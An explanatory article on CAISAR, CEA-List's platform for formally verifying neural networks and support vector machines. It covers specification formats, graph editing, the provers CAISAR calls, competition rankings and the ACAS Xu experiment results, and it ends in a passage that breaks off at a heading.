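# CAISAR, CEA-List's platform for specifying and verifying machine learning models

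## What is CAISAR, and what problem was it built to solve?

CAISAR (Characterizing AI Safety And Robustness) is open-source software for specifying precisely what a machine learning model should do and checking, by mathematical proof, whether the model does it. It comes from CEA-List, the digital systems institute of France's Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission (CEA). CEA credits CAISAR to the AISER (Artificial Intelligence Safety, Explainability and Robustness) research group, which CEA-List's Software Safety and Security Laboratory formed when it took up AI. The laboratory writes programs that search other programs for errors and vulnerabilities. The first paper on CAISAR appeared in 2022, and the current version, 5.0, was released on 19 December 2025 (CAISAR, 2025).

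A user gives CAISAR a trained model file and a text file stating a property the model should have, then runs the command `caisar verify --prover=PROVER FILE`. CAISAR translates the model and the property into a format that the chosen prover accepts, runs the prover and prints its answer. The provers are outside programs, such as Marabou and PyRAT, which the user must install separately, according to the software's README file, CEA-List's *CAISAR*. *La confiance avec le contrôle* (Ardouin, Alberti and Girard-Satabin, 2026) lists three possible answers: valid, invalid and undetermined. "Invalid" means that the property fails for at least one input, called a counterexample. "Undetermined" means that the prover did not establish whether the property holds.

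### Proving something about a model

Running a model on ten thousand test inputs yields knowledge about ten thousand inputs. Formal verification aims at all of them: it means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated property for every input in a given set. The workshop paper that introduced the platform, by Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022), in *CAISAR*, puts the task in a general form:

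∀x ∈ 𝒳, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x), x)

Here f is the program, 𝒳 is the set of possible inputs, P is a condition that selects the inputs of interest, and Q is the condition that the output must meet for those inputs. Q also takes x as an argument because whether an output is good often depends on the input. The specification is the precise statement of all this. A prover can refute it by finding a single x that satisfies P and violates Q.

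A neural network fits this form because it is a mathematical function, f : ℝᵐ → ℝⁿ, that takes a list of m numbers and returns a list of n numbers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix learned in training, adds a learned list of numbers, and replaces every negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU). A classifier returns one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Such a network has no loops, which often make ordinary programs hard to verify, but proofs about it are still hard because each ReLU splits the calculation into two cases, so the number of cases can double with every ReLU. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) points out that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, which means that no known method has a running time that stays manageable in the worst case.

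CAISAR also accepts support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Training a support vector machine keeps the examples on or near the border between two classes (the support vectors). The machine then classifies a new input by computing which side of the border it falls on. With more than two classes, training produces a border for each pair of classes, and the machine outputs the class that wins the most comparisons.

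A concrete example of P and Q comes from a cruise-control network in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023). The network's inputs are the car's own speed x₀, the relative speed x₁ of another car, and the distance x₂ between them. Its output y₀ is an acceleration. P requires x₀ to be between 0 and 50, x₁ between −50 and 50, and x₂ between 0 and 150. Q requires y₀ to be between −3 and 1. A proof would cover every combination of speeds and distances within P's limits, and a single such combination with an output of 1.2 would show that the property is false.

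### Local robustness

The cruise-control property is easy to write because each input has a meaning. But nobody can write the condition P that holds for all pictures of a cat and for nothing else. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) discuss this problem for self-driving cars in *CAMUS*, an earlier paper by two of CAISAR's authors. One would like to prove that the car detects every pedestrian in every image, whatever the weather or the camera angle, but there is "no exact characterization of what a pedestrian is or looks like". They add that a program that could reliably pick out the images with pedestrians would already have solved the problem the network is meant to solve.

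Research found a way around this in a defect of the networks themselves. Szegedy and colleagues had shown that even very accurate image classifiers can change their answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to see. The absence of this defect is something one can state without saying what a cat is. Local robustness is the property that small changes to one given input do not change the model's answer. In the notation of Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*:

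∀x′, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Here x is a particular image, x′ is any neighbouring image, ε is the largest change considered, and f gives the class that the model picks. The distance ‖x − x′‖ is usually the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, x′ can be any image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than 0.01.

Ardouin and colleagues illustrate a failure with a network that tells cats from dogs. For one image, it gives scores of 2.4 for cat and 17.2 for dog, so the answer is dog. For a very similar image, the scores are 5.57 for cat and 5.56 for dog, and the answer changes to cat.

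A simplified example with two inputs shows what a proof looks like. Suppose the dog score minus the cat score is 3x₁ − 2x₂. At x = (0.6, 0.5) the difference is 0.8, so the answer is dog. If each input can change by at most ε = 0.1, the difference falls most when x₁ decreases by 0.1 and x₂ increases by 0.1, which lowers it by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The difference is therefore always at least 0.3, which proves that the answer stays dog for all of the infinitely many neighbours. With ε = 0.2, the worst case lowers the difference by 1.0, and the point (0.4, 0.7), where the difference is −0.2, is a counterexample. Real networks have thousands of ReLU operations between the input and the scores, so the worst case is no longer obvious.

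Local robustness is therefore an attractive research target, because the same formula applies to any classifier and any image, and it needs no expert knowledge. It is also a rather weak property. A network that labels every image "cat" satisfies the formula, and since x is fixed, a proof around one image implies nothing about images further away. Global robustness, which lets x range over the whole input domain, would fix the second weakness, but in 2019 the CAMUS paper called it intractable and gave this as the reason everyone worked on the local version.

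CAISAR's manual deals with the constant-answer problem by using a slightly stronger requirement than the formula. Its tutorial *(Local) Robustness of MNIST dataset*, which uses images of handwritten digits, requires every neighbour of an image to receive that image's correct label from the dataset. The tutorial checks a hundred images of 784 pixels each, and the prover returns "Invalid", meaning the property fails for at least one of them. The version of CAISAR in the tutorial could not identify which. The large perturbation makes this failure less damning. The specification sets ε to 0.375, more than a third of the way from black to white, although the accompanying text describes a 1 percent perturbation.

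### The standard formats, ONNX and VNN-LIB

A prover needs the network in one file and the property in another. For the network, the field has settled on ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that machine learning frameworks such as PyTorch can export. An ONNX file stores a network as a graph. Each node is an operation, for instance a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and the edges show which result feeds into which operation. For the property there is VNN-LIB, which the yearly competition of neural network provers, VNN-COMP, adopted. In version 1 of VNN-LIB, variables that begin with X stand for the network's inputs and variables that begin with Y for its outputs. The cruise-control property would look like this:

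```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const X_2 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 50.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -50.0))
(assert (<= X_1 50.0))
(assert (>= X_2 0.0))
(assert (<= X_2 150.0))

(assert (or (< Y_0 -3.0) (> Y_0 1.0)))
```

The last line describes the bad outputs. A VNN-LIB file defines a search for an input that satisfies all its lines, so the person who writes it has to turn "for every input, the output is good" into "there is an input whose output is bad". If the prover shows that no such input exists, the original property holds.

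Version 1 allows roughly what local robustness needs and little more. A file can set lower and upper bounds on each input, set bounds on the outputs, and compare outputs with one another, as in "the score for dog is at least the score for cat". These constraints all apply to a single run of a single network. Version 1 therefore cannot express that a compressed copy of a network gives nearly the same outputs as the original, which involves two networks, or global robustness, which compares two runs of one network on inputs that both vary. People have worked around this by merging several models into one ONNX file before verification. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that the verified file is then no longer the one that is used.

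Version 1 is also verbose. It has no variables for whole images, so a robustness property for a 784-pixel digit needs one declaration and two bounds per pixel, which takes 2,352 lines before any about the output, whereas the formula above fits on one line.

Version 1 of VNN-LIB also left the meaning of its files unclear. It never fixed a grammar, and Roy and colleagues report that provers ended up with incompatible variants. It also offers no way to specify whether the arithmetic is that of exact real numbers, which many provers assume, or the rounded arithmetic that computers perform. ONNX is similarly imprecise. Cordeiro and colleagues note that its documentation defines convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, in a single sentence without a formula. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, which its developers announced on the vnn-list mailing list in December 2025, adds a formal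 grammar, number types and properties over several networks, none of which was available when work on CAISAR started.

### Too many tools

In 2022, Girard-Satabin and colleagues counted more than 20 tools for verifying machine learning models that had come out in under five years, some of them already abandoned. The tools read different file formats, handled different kinds of model and used different methods. Some use a general logic engine to search exhaustively for a counterexample (satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT). Some recast the question as an optimisation problem in which certain variables must be whole numbers. Others compute a region that is certain to contain every possible output and check whether the region is safe (abstract interpretation). A way of writing the problem that suits one method may not work for another, so an engineer who wanted to check a result with a second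 tool often had to rewrite the problem from the beginning, and the two results could be hard to compare. No tool was best at everything, so an engineer with a model to certify had to know the field well enough to pick one.

To address this, the 2022 paper proposes that CAISAR should offer a single interface to very different tools, including future ones, so that users can state a property once without caring which prover handles it. It should also provide common modelling and comparable answers. Agreement between provers with different methods is meant to give users more confidence than one prover could, which seems right as long as the provers don't share a mistake, for example in how they read the ONNX file.

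The more ambitious aim was to combine provers, so that one tool might split the input space into pieces for a second tool to check, or compute rough bounds for an exact method to tighten. The 2022 version was simpler. It could run several provers on the same task and summarise which had succeeded, and it let users state a property of a pipeline, such as a network whose outputs go into a support vector machine.

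Finally, CAISAR was meant to choose the verification strategy automatically, using a growing record of which provers had done well on which problems. The paper calls this a long-term goal. In 2025, Alberti and colleagues still described such heuristics as under development, and the basic command in the version 5.0 README has the user name the prover. Users therefore still have to choose a prover, which was the 2022 paper's main complaint, but the choice is less of a burden because switching provers means changing one word.

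### Building on Why3

CAISAR builds on Why3, an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. Why3 has been in development since 2010, and François Bobot, one of its original developers, also worked on CAISAR. Why3 takes a program and a specification written in its own language, WhyML, derives the logical statements that must be true for the program to be correct, and passes them to any of a range of provers. CAISAR's developers wanted the same arrangement for machine learning, with a single specification language that works with many provers. WhyML also suited them because it checks the types of all expressions and does not restrict the form of P and Q. The 2022 paper suggests that users could state fairness or privacy properties in WhyML as easily as robustness, since these too have mathematical definitions, but it does not work out an example.

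Another candidate was Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, whose project server hosts CAISAR's own source code. A neural network is only arithmetic, so it can be written as a C program and analysed with EVA, the Frama-C plugin that computes which values a program's variables can take. Girard-Satabin and colleagues tried this on simple properties and found that EVA scaled poorly. A naive Python tool written only for neural networks soon did better. Producing C code that EVA could handle was also hard. The paper gives no running times or network sizes for these trials, so it is difficult to judge how wide the gap was or whether more effort would have closed it. The team argued that networks and C programs differ so much in structure that they pose different verification problems, and concluded that a specialised platform was a better use of their effort. Why3 could not read a neural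 network either, but it could send verification problems to provers designed for networks once the team had written the missing parts.

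## How does CAISAR turn a written property into a question that a prover can answer?

CAISAR's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and one of its properties illustrates nearly every step of the translation. ACAS Xu models two aircraft as seen from above: the "ownship", which carries the system, and an "intruder". It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right. Verification researchers use a version made up of 45 neural networks, each for a different combination of previous advisory and time until vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ, and the two aircraft's speeds, v_own and v_int. MathWorks gives the units as feet, radians and feet per second. The network returns one score per advisory, and the system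 selects the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues proposed ten properties for these networks in 2017. Property 1, which also appears in CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship:

ρ ≥ 55947.691 ∧ v_own ≥ 1145 ∧ v_int ≤ 60 ⇒ score(clear of conflict) ≤ 1500

The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score, so the ceiling of 1500 limits how strongly it can reject "clear of conflict" in a harmless situation. The network can still recommend another advisory if that one scores lower.

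### The embedding gap

The network never receives the number 1145 and never returns the number 1500. Its developers trained it on rescaled values, so the software around it subtracts a typical value from each input and divides by the width of that input's range. The ownship's speed runs from 100 to 1200, with a midpoint of 650 and a width of 1100, so 1145 becomes (1145 − 650) / 1100 = 0.45. An intruder speed of 60 becomes −0.45 in the same way. For the scores, the typical value is 7.5189 and the width is 373.9499, so the ceiling becomes

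(1500 − 7.5189) / 373.9499 ≈ 3.991

A VNN-LIB file for the original network therefore has to contain 0.45, −0.45 and 3.991. Alberti and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between a property in real-world units and the rescaled numbers. CAISAR's older tutorial left users to convert the values by hand, with rescaled limits adapted from the Marabou prover's repository. An aviation expert who knows why the ceiling is 1500 can't easily check a file that contains 3.991. And if someone rescales with the wrong midpoint, the prover will give a correct answer about a different property from the one intended.

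Since release 2.0, CAISAR's ACAS Xu example has stated the rescaling in the specification itself. In simplified form, with shortened constants and new names, property 1 looks like this:

```
let function real_score y = (y .* 373.9499) .+ 7.5189

let clear_score (x: input) : t
  requires { has_length x 5 }
  requires { x[distance] .>= 55947.691 }
  requires { x[own_speed] .>= 1145.0 }
  requires { x[intruder_speed] .<= 60.0 }
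  ensures  { result .<= 1500.0 }
= let scaled = mapi x rescale in
  real_score (nn @@ scaled)[clear_of_conflict]
```

The dots mark arithmetic on floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that computers use. The `requires` lines give the conditions on the input, and the `ensures` line gives the condition on the result. The last two lines are a small program that rescales the five inputs, runs the network, picks out one score and converts it back to real units. The full version also confines each input to its valid range. Why3 generates the logical statement to prove from this contract, which is that every input meeting the `requires` conditions leads to a result of at most 1500.

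This closes the gap only to the extent that the specification matches the deployed software. If the aircraft's code used a different midpoint from the one in the file, CAISAR could not detect the difference. But the rescaling constants are now visible next to the property they affect. Alberti and colleagues also count the mismatch between exact and rounded arithmetic as part of the gap, and writing down the rescaling does not address that mismatch.

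### Built-ins and interpretation

WhyML has no constructs for neural networks, so CAISAR adds a small vocabulary for them. `read_model` loads a model from a file, and `nn @@ v` applies the model `nn` to `v`, a vector of numbers. Other built-ins give the length of a vector, select an element, subtract one vector from another, or apply a function to every element (`mapi`). `read_dataset` loads labelled examples from a spreadsheet file. CAISAR's manual from around release 1.0 justifies this choice on the grounds that machine learning programs do a lot of vector arithmetic and have hardly any loops or conditionals, so they don't need most of Why3's features for ordinary programs.

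Some of these built-ins have ordinary WhyML definitions. For instance, the one that checks a condition on a whole vector means that the condition holds at every valid position. But the central ones, such as `@@`, have no WhyML definition. CAISAR's interpreter defines their meaning, so readers have to consult its source code to find out exactly what `nn @@ v` means.

Interpretation is the first step of the translation. CAISAR computes everything it can compute at once and replaces each vector by its elements. For property 1, it loads the network file, turns `x` into five separate variables x₀ to x₄, and turns `mapi x rescale` into five separate expressions. Writing m and r for the typical values and widths, the property becomes:

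for all x₀, …, x₄ within the limits: 373.9499 · nn((x₀ − m₀)/r₀, …, (x₄ − m₄)/r₄)[clear of conflict] + 7.5189 ≤ 1500

CAISAR handles datasets the same way. It turns a robustness property over a hundred images into a hundred properties, one around each image, all of which must hold.

At this step, CAISAR can unroll a vector only if its size is known in advance, either because the user states it (`has_length x 5`) or because it follows from other conditions. Since release 2.0, CAISAR has shown an error message requesting the length if it is missing. CAISAR cannot handle a property that should hold for inputs of every length, such as sentences, unless the user fixes a length.

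CAISAR also does not directly support alternating quantifiers, as in "for every position of the intruder, there is a speed at which the network reports no conflict". The provers search for one set of numbers that breaks the property. To break this one, they would have to find a position at which the network reports a conflict at every speed, and VNN-LIB can't express that "every" because its formulas have no quantifiers.

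### Moving part of the specification into the network

After interpretation, property 1 contains arithmetic that VNN-LIB version 1 can't express, because the format has no way to specify that the network receives (x₃ − 650)/1100 instead of x₃. CAISAR solves this by graph editing, which moves the arithmetic out of the formula and into the network.

CAISAR first converts the model into its own format, the Neural Intermediate Representation (NIR). Like ONNX, the NIR is a graph of operations, and each node also records the shape and type of its data. CAISAR can convert ONNX files, files in the older NNet format and support vector machines to the NIR, and can export the graph as ONNX. It supports only some ONNX operations, of which there were 193 when Alberti and colleagues wrote, so some models will fail to convert. Coverage has grown with newer releases, and version 4.0 (June 2025) added the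 operations of quantised networks, which store their numbers with fewer bits.

For property 1, CAISAR inserts nodes that subtract and divide before the network, and nodes that multiply and add after it. The result is a new network that takes feet, radians and feet per second and returns a score on the original scale. Apart from the valid ranges, the VNN-LIB file then needs only the numbers from the original property:

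```
(assert (>= X_0 55947.691))
(assert (>= X_3 1145.0))
(assert (<= X_4 60.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 1500.0))
```

The last line should technically be "more than 1500", since a score of exactly 1500 is allowed. According to CAISAR's manual, Marabou and the VNN-LIB provers do not support strict inequalities, so CAISAR replaces them with non-strict ones. The developers concede that this is "not correct in general" but say it is common practice. For property 1, the worst outcome is a false alarm about an input that scores exactly 1500.

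Alberti and colleagues explain the general technique with an example that uses two networks. The network nn₁ takes one input and nn₂ takes two, and the property is that, for all x₀, x₁ and ε within certain limits,

nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn₁(x₀) > 0

VNN-LIB version 1 cannot express this, because the formula does arithmetic on an input, involves two networks, and feeds the output of one into the other. CAISAR therefore builds a third network, nn₃, with three inputs. Nodes called Gather pick out x₀, x₁ and ε from the input. An Add node computes x₁ + ε, and a copy of nn₁ processes x₁. A Concat node joins these two results into a vector, which becomes the input of a copy of nn₂. A second copy of nn₁ processes x₀, and a final Add node sums the two outputs. The property is now

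nn₃(x₀, x₁, ε) > 0

which VNN-LIB version 1 can express.

A toy example uses nn₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and nn₂(a, b) = b − a, with x₀ = 1, x₁ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1. The first copy of nn₁ returns 0.6 and the Add node returns 0.9, so nn₂ returns 0.3. The second copy of nn₁ returns 1, and nn₃ returns 1.3. The same method can compare a network with a compressed version of itself. Both networks receive the same input, a subtraction node computes the difference between their outputs, and the VNN-LIB file sets the limit on that difference.

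CAISAR finds the parts to move by working through the formula from the top. When it reaches an expression that VNN-LIB can't represent but the NIR can, it adds the corresponding nodes to the graph and replaces the expression in the formula with the new network's output. This helps because provers support far more operations inside a network than inside a property. Before release 2.0, users could write properties about several networks, but CAISAR could not turn them into queries. Release 2.0 added this ability, which works "within particular patterns", according to the release notes.

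The patterns leave out conditionals. ONNX has an If operation, but few provers support it, and avoiding it would mean splitting the formula into a separate query for each branch. Alberti and colleagues therefore restrict graph editing to simple arithmetic.

Graph editing also slows the provers. Interpretation breaks every vector into single numbers, so the new graph handles inputs one at a time and then reassembles them, but provers are fastest on large blocks of numbers. Five inputs are enough to cause many timeouts in the ACAS Xu experiments, and a 784-pixel image would need far more nodes to separate and reassemble its inputs. Alberti and colleagues leave open how much of a specification should go into the network.

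Roy and colleagues' objection to merged files also applies to graph editing, because nn₃ is not the network in use. Automatic merging is surely safer than merging by hand, but the published papers on CAISAR do not prove that the new formula and network always mean the same as the old ones. Such a proof would also need an exact definition of every ONNX operation involved, which ONNX does not provide. Users can inspect the edited network by saving it as an ONNX file with CAISAR's `--onnx-out-dir` option. They could then run both versions on sample inputs and compare the outputs, though this would not prove that the two are equivalent.

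### Provers that do not read networks

Unlike Marabou or PyRAT, general logic engines such as CVC5 and Z3 have no built-in representation of networks. CAISAR therefore writes the whole network as a formula in SMT-LIB, the standard language of those engines. Every intermediate result becomes a variable defined by an equation. The toy network nn₁ above would become two statements: h = 2x − 1, and y = h if h ≥ 0, otherwise y = 0. A real network produces thousands of such statements.

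Not every prover accepts every formula, so Why3 makes final changes to suit the chosen prover. Marabou, for example, did not support "or" when CAISAR's developers wrote the ACAS Xu tutorial. CAISAR therefore splits a goal containing "or" into several sub-goals, runs Marabou on each and combines the results into a single answer.

### Support vector machines

A support vector machine has no layers, but its calculation is also a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, so CAISAR can write it as an NIR graph. For two classes, the machine computes

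i + Σ c₁ · f(x ⊗ S₁) − Σ c₂ · f(x ⊗ S₂)

The sums run over the support vectors S₁ of the first class and S₂ of the second. In the simplest case, x ⊗ S multiplies x and S element by element and adds the results. The function f is optional. Training sets the coefficients c and the constant i. The machine picks the first class if the total is positive and the second if it is negative. Suppose the first class has one support vector, (1, 1), the second has one, (−1, −1), both coefficients are 0.5, and i = 0. For the input (3, 1), the total is 0.5 · 4 − 0.5 · (−4) = 4, so the machine picks the first class.

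The graph has three stages. The first computes the kernel, f(x ⊗ S), for all the support vectors. The second compares each pair of classes by multiplying the kernel values by that pair's coefficients, adding the constant and checking the sign. The third counts the votes. With ten classes, there are 45 comparisons, and each class gets between 0 and 9 votes.

Release 4.0 completed this translation, and 5.0 extended it to radial basis function kernels, which allow curved boundaries between classes. A prover made for neural networks can now check the graph, so users no longer need a specialised prover for support vector machines, although the check is considerably slower.

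### Global robustness

Release 5.0 added support for global robustness. (A release 6.0 has since appeared in CAISAR's listing in the OCaml package index.) The obvious definition takes the formula for local robustness and lets both inputs vary:

∀x, x′, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

A network would have to give every input the same label to satisfy this, so hardly any useful classifier does. If a network divides a continuous range of inputs into two classes, two inputs on either side of the border can be arbitrarily close and still get different labels.

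Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, avoid the problem by excusing the network where it is unsure:

∀x, x′, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ∧ conf(f(x)) > κ ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

Here conf is the probability that the network assigns to its chosen class, and κ is a threshold such as 0.9. The probabilities come from softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With two classes, a confidence above 0.9 means that the higher score exceeds the other by more than ln 9 ≈ 2.2. In its news item for version 5.0, CAISAR (2025) describes the new feature as "confidence-based properties", which suggests a definition of this kind. Alberti and colleagues had named such properties as a next step in their 2025 paper.

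Checking this property takes two runs of the same network, because x is no longer a known image with a known class. The prover has to compare two unknown outputs, and a counterexample is a pair of inputs, which makes this a 2-safety property. The usual solution is to put two copies of the network side by side in one larger network. CAISAR's editing produces this kind of graph (nn₃ contains nn₁ twice). But two copies have twice as many ReLUs, which can square the number of cases the prover has to check.

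Softmax is also difficult to handle, because provers such as Marabou accept only functions made of straight-line pieces, and softmax is curved. Athavale and colleagues approximate it with 35 straight segments and prove a bound on the error. The error is tiny with two classes, but with five the bound is about 0.34, so proving the property for κ = 0.9 on the real network requires proving it for κ of about 0.56 on the approximated one.

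The tests used four networks with at most 50 neurons each. For a network that rates credit applicants, Marabou found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property above 0.75. The same formula covers fairness if x and x′ differ in a sensitive attribute and are otherwise close. On a network that predicts reoffending, Marabou found pairs of inputs that differed in ethnicity and got different answers even at a threshold of 0.99. It proved the property only at 0.999, and the proof took almost three hours.

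Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that the 2024 definition is often too strict. For example, the scores of the cat-and-dog network described earlier amount to a confidence of nearly 1 in "dog" for the first image and about 0.5025 in "cat" for the very similar second one. If the two images are within ε of each other, they violate the 2024 definition, because the first answer was confident and the second was different. The 2026 definition requires equal classes only when both answers are confident, so it allows this pair. That seems reasonable if a person reviews the unsure cases, but less so if the system acts on every answer. The paper also presents a separate tool, TwoSafe, which follows both runs together and bounds the difference between them at each layer. It handles networks with 500 ReLUs, while the earlier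 method reached 15.

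## Which provers does CAISAR run, and how reliable are the answers?

CAISAR can call nine outside tools. Marabou, PyRAT, alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum check neural networks, SAVer checks support vector machines, and Z3, CVC5 and Alt-Ergo are general logic engines. The ninth, AIMOS, tests models without proving anything about them.

### How the provers work

A network with one input x, between 0 and 1, is enough to show how the methods differ. The network computes h = 2x − 1, then y = max(0, h), and returns z = y − 2x. The property to prove is z ≤ 0.5, which is true because z always lies between −1 and 0.

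Marabou searches for a counterexample with a modified form of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. A ReLU is not linear, so Marabou at first relaxes the relation between h and y. It might then find x = 0, h = −1, y = 1 and z = 1. These values violate the property, but the network can't produce them, because max(0, −1) is 0. If Marabou can't repair such a candidate, it splits the problem into two linear cases. When h ≤ 0, y is 0 and z = −2x, which is at most 0. When h ≥ 0, y is 2x − 1 and z is −1. The property holds because z doesn't exceed 0.5 in either case.

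PyRAT, which CEA has been developing since 2019, computes a region that is certain to contain every possible output. Its simplest method uses intervals. In the example, y lies between 0 and 1 and 2x lies between 0 and 2, so z must lie between −2 and 1. This range is correct but too wide to prove z ≤ 0.5, because interval arithmetic ignores that y and 2x depend on the same x. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes a more precise method based on zonotopes, symmetrical shapes that preserve such dependencies. In the example, y always lies between 0.5h and 0.5h + 0.5. Substituting this into z = y − 2x gives a range from −1.5 to 0, which proves the property. PyRAT can also cut the input range into pieces and check each one. Here, a cut at x = 0.5 would allow even plain intervals to prove the property. If the region is still too large when time runs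 out, the property remains undetermined.

Alpha-beta-CROWN also encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and uses them to bound the output by linear functions of the input. The upper line, 0.5h + 0.5, gives z ≤ −x, so z is at most 0. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 gives z ≥ −2, and a slope of 1 gives z ≥ −1, which is exact. Alpha-beta-CROWN searches for good slopes. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits ReLUs into cases and computes new bounds for each case, a strategy called branch and bound. It does much of this work on graphics processors, which can handle many cases at once.

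nnenum describes the reachable outputs with star sets, which are similar to zonotopes but can carry extra linear constraints. It starts with rough approximations and makes them more exact when necessary. SAVer applies intervals and zonotopes to support vector machines, and it can only check robustness. Z3, CVC5 and Alt-Ergo have to work through the network equation by equation, which is expensive.

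AIMOS changes a model's inputs in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks whether it does. In 2022, Girard-Satabin and colleagues used it to test whether mirroring the situation also mirrored the advisory in all 45 ACAS Xu networks. On average, the networks gave the expected answer in 89.7% of cases where the "previous answer" was clear of conflict, 95.9% where it was weak left, 95.3% for strong left, 99.6% for weak right and 99.8% for strong right. The paper does not explain why the rates were lower for left than for right. A mismatch is a concrete example of asymmetry, but even a rate of 100% would not prove that the networks behave symmetrically on inputs AIMOS had not tried.

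### Competition results

The best public comparison of these provers is VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* ranks alpha-beta-CROWN first, PyRAT third and nnenum sixth out of seven (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* again ranks alpha-beta-CROWN first and PyRAT third, with nnenum eleventh out of 13 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Marabou did not enter in either year.

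In the main track of 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems, and PyRAT came third with 2,679. PyRAT received no penalties for wrong answers, and alpha-beta-CROWN received one. nnenum received 58 for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, 54 of them on one set of problems about sentence classifiers. Second place went to a newcomer, Vibecheck, which nnenum's research group produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Vibecheck is not on CAISAR's 2025 list of provers.

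These rankings probably overstate how well the provers would perform for an ordinary user. The teams choose their own settings, and several adapt them to each set of problems. The organisers also let each team choose between machines with powerful graphics processors and machines with 64 processor cores.

### Choosing a prover in practice

CAISAR does not use such rankings to pick a prover. The user names one, as in this shortened command for the first ACAS Xu property:

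```
caisar verify acasxu.why --goal :P1 --prover nnenum -t 120s -m 8GB
```

The last two options limit time and memory. To check an answer, the user reruns the command with another prover's name and compares the results, which is most of what "orchestration" has meant so far.

The user may also have to choose a prover's settings. *Artifact for CAV submission 169* (2025), the experiment archive for an earlier version of the 2025 tool paper, uses one PyRAT configuration for rescaled ACAS Xu properties and another for properties in real units. Release 5.0 made choosing settings somewhat easier by adding a `prover-precision` option, which adjusts the balance between precision and speed for every supported prover.

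In 2025, Alberti and colleagues were still developing a way for CAISAR to choose a prover automatically. This feature does not appear in the release notes by Girard-Satabin and colleagues up to version 5.0.

### The ACAS Xu experiments

The main experiment in the 2025 paper tested ten ACAS Xu properties, each on one of the 45 networks. The provers received every property both already rescaled, as in earlier research, and in real units, which required graph editing. Alberti and colleagues averaged the times over three runs. The networks are small by current standards. Each has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, while the largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 has 138 million parameters.

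Marabou and its Python interface, maraboupy, count as separate provers in the experiment because maraboupy accepts more ONNX operations. In the table, proofs and counterexamples count as answers, while timeouts and crashes count as no answer.

| Prover | Answers, rescaled form | Of these, false | Answers after graph editing | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
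| maraboupy | 8 of 10 | 1 | 4 of 10 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 6 of 10 | 0 | 2 of 10 | 0 |
| nnenum | 10 of 10 | 0 | 7 of 10 | 0 |

Plain Marabou failed on every edited network because it does not support Concat, an operation that graph editing needs.

PyRAT proved six properties in rescaled form, but after graph editing it proved only properties 1 and 2 and timed out on the rest. Its running time rose from 8 to 11 seconds on property 1 and from 19 to 38 seconds on property 2, while property 10 went from 13 seconds to a timeout after about four minutes.

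nnenum did much better. It answered all ten rescaled properties, eight with a proof and two with a counterexample, and nine of the ten took 7 seconds or less. After graph editing, it gave the same answer on seven properties and needed at most 3 extra seconds for each. It crashed on the other three, which Alberti and colleagues attribute to a known bug in the part of nnenum that reads ONNX files. So the edited networks are not hard for every prover. The seven matching answers are also some evidence that graph editing preserves the meaning of these properties, although they are too few to rule out mistakes in other cases.

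The most worrying results came from maraboupy. After graph editing, it reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9, which it had proved in rescaled form. It also reported counterexamples to property 10 in both forms, although Marabou, PyRAT and nnenum had proved that property. It timed out on the remaining six edited networks, so every answer it gave after graph editing was false.

Alberti and colleagues suggest that numerical precision may explain the false counterexample to the rescaled property 10. CAISAR writes its specifications with double-precision numbers, which have about 16 significant digits, but the ACAS Xu networks use single precision, which has about 7. maraboupy had also warned of degraded arithmetic on this property. The team also found an inconsistency between maraboupy and plain Marabou and reported it to Marabou's developers.

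Comparing the provers' answers, which CAISAR makes easy, exposed these errors, and that is a good reason to run more than one prover. Comparison is less useful for catching an error in CAISAR itself, because every prover would then receive the same incorrect query. A user can also check a counterexample by running the original network on it, but there is no equally simple check for a proof.

PyRAT's four timeouts on the rescaled properties look out of date. At VNN-COMP 2026, it solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, each with a 116-second limit. The competition used a newer version of PyRAT on a machine with a graphics processor, so the two results are hard to compare directly. Nobody has published a repeat of the graph-editing experiment under those conditions. Alpha-beta-CROWN, the strongest prover on CAISAR's list, also solved all 186. CAISAR has supported it since 2023, but none of the 2025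 paper's result tables include it, so its performance on edited networks is unknown.

### Support vector machines and pairs of networks

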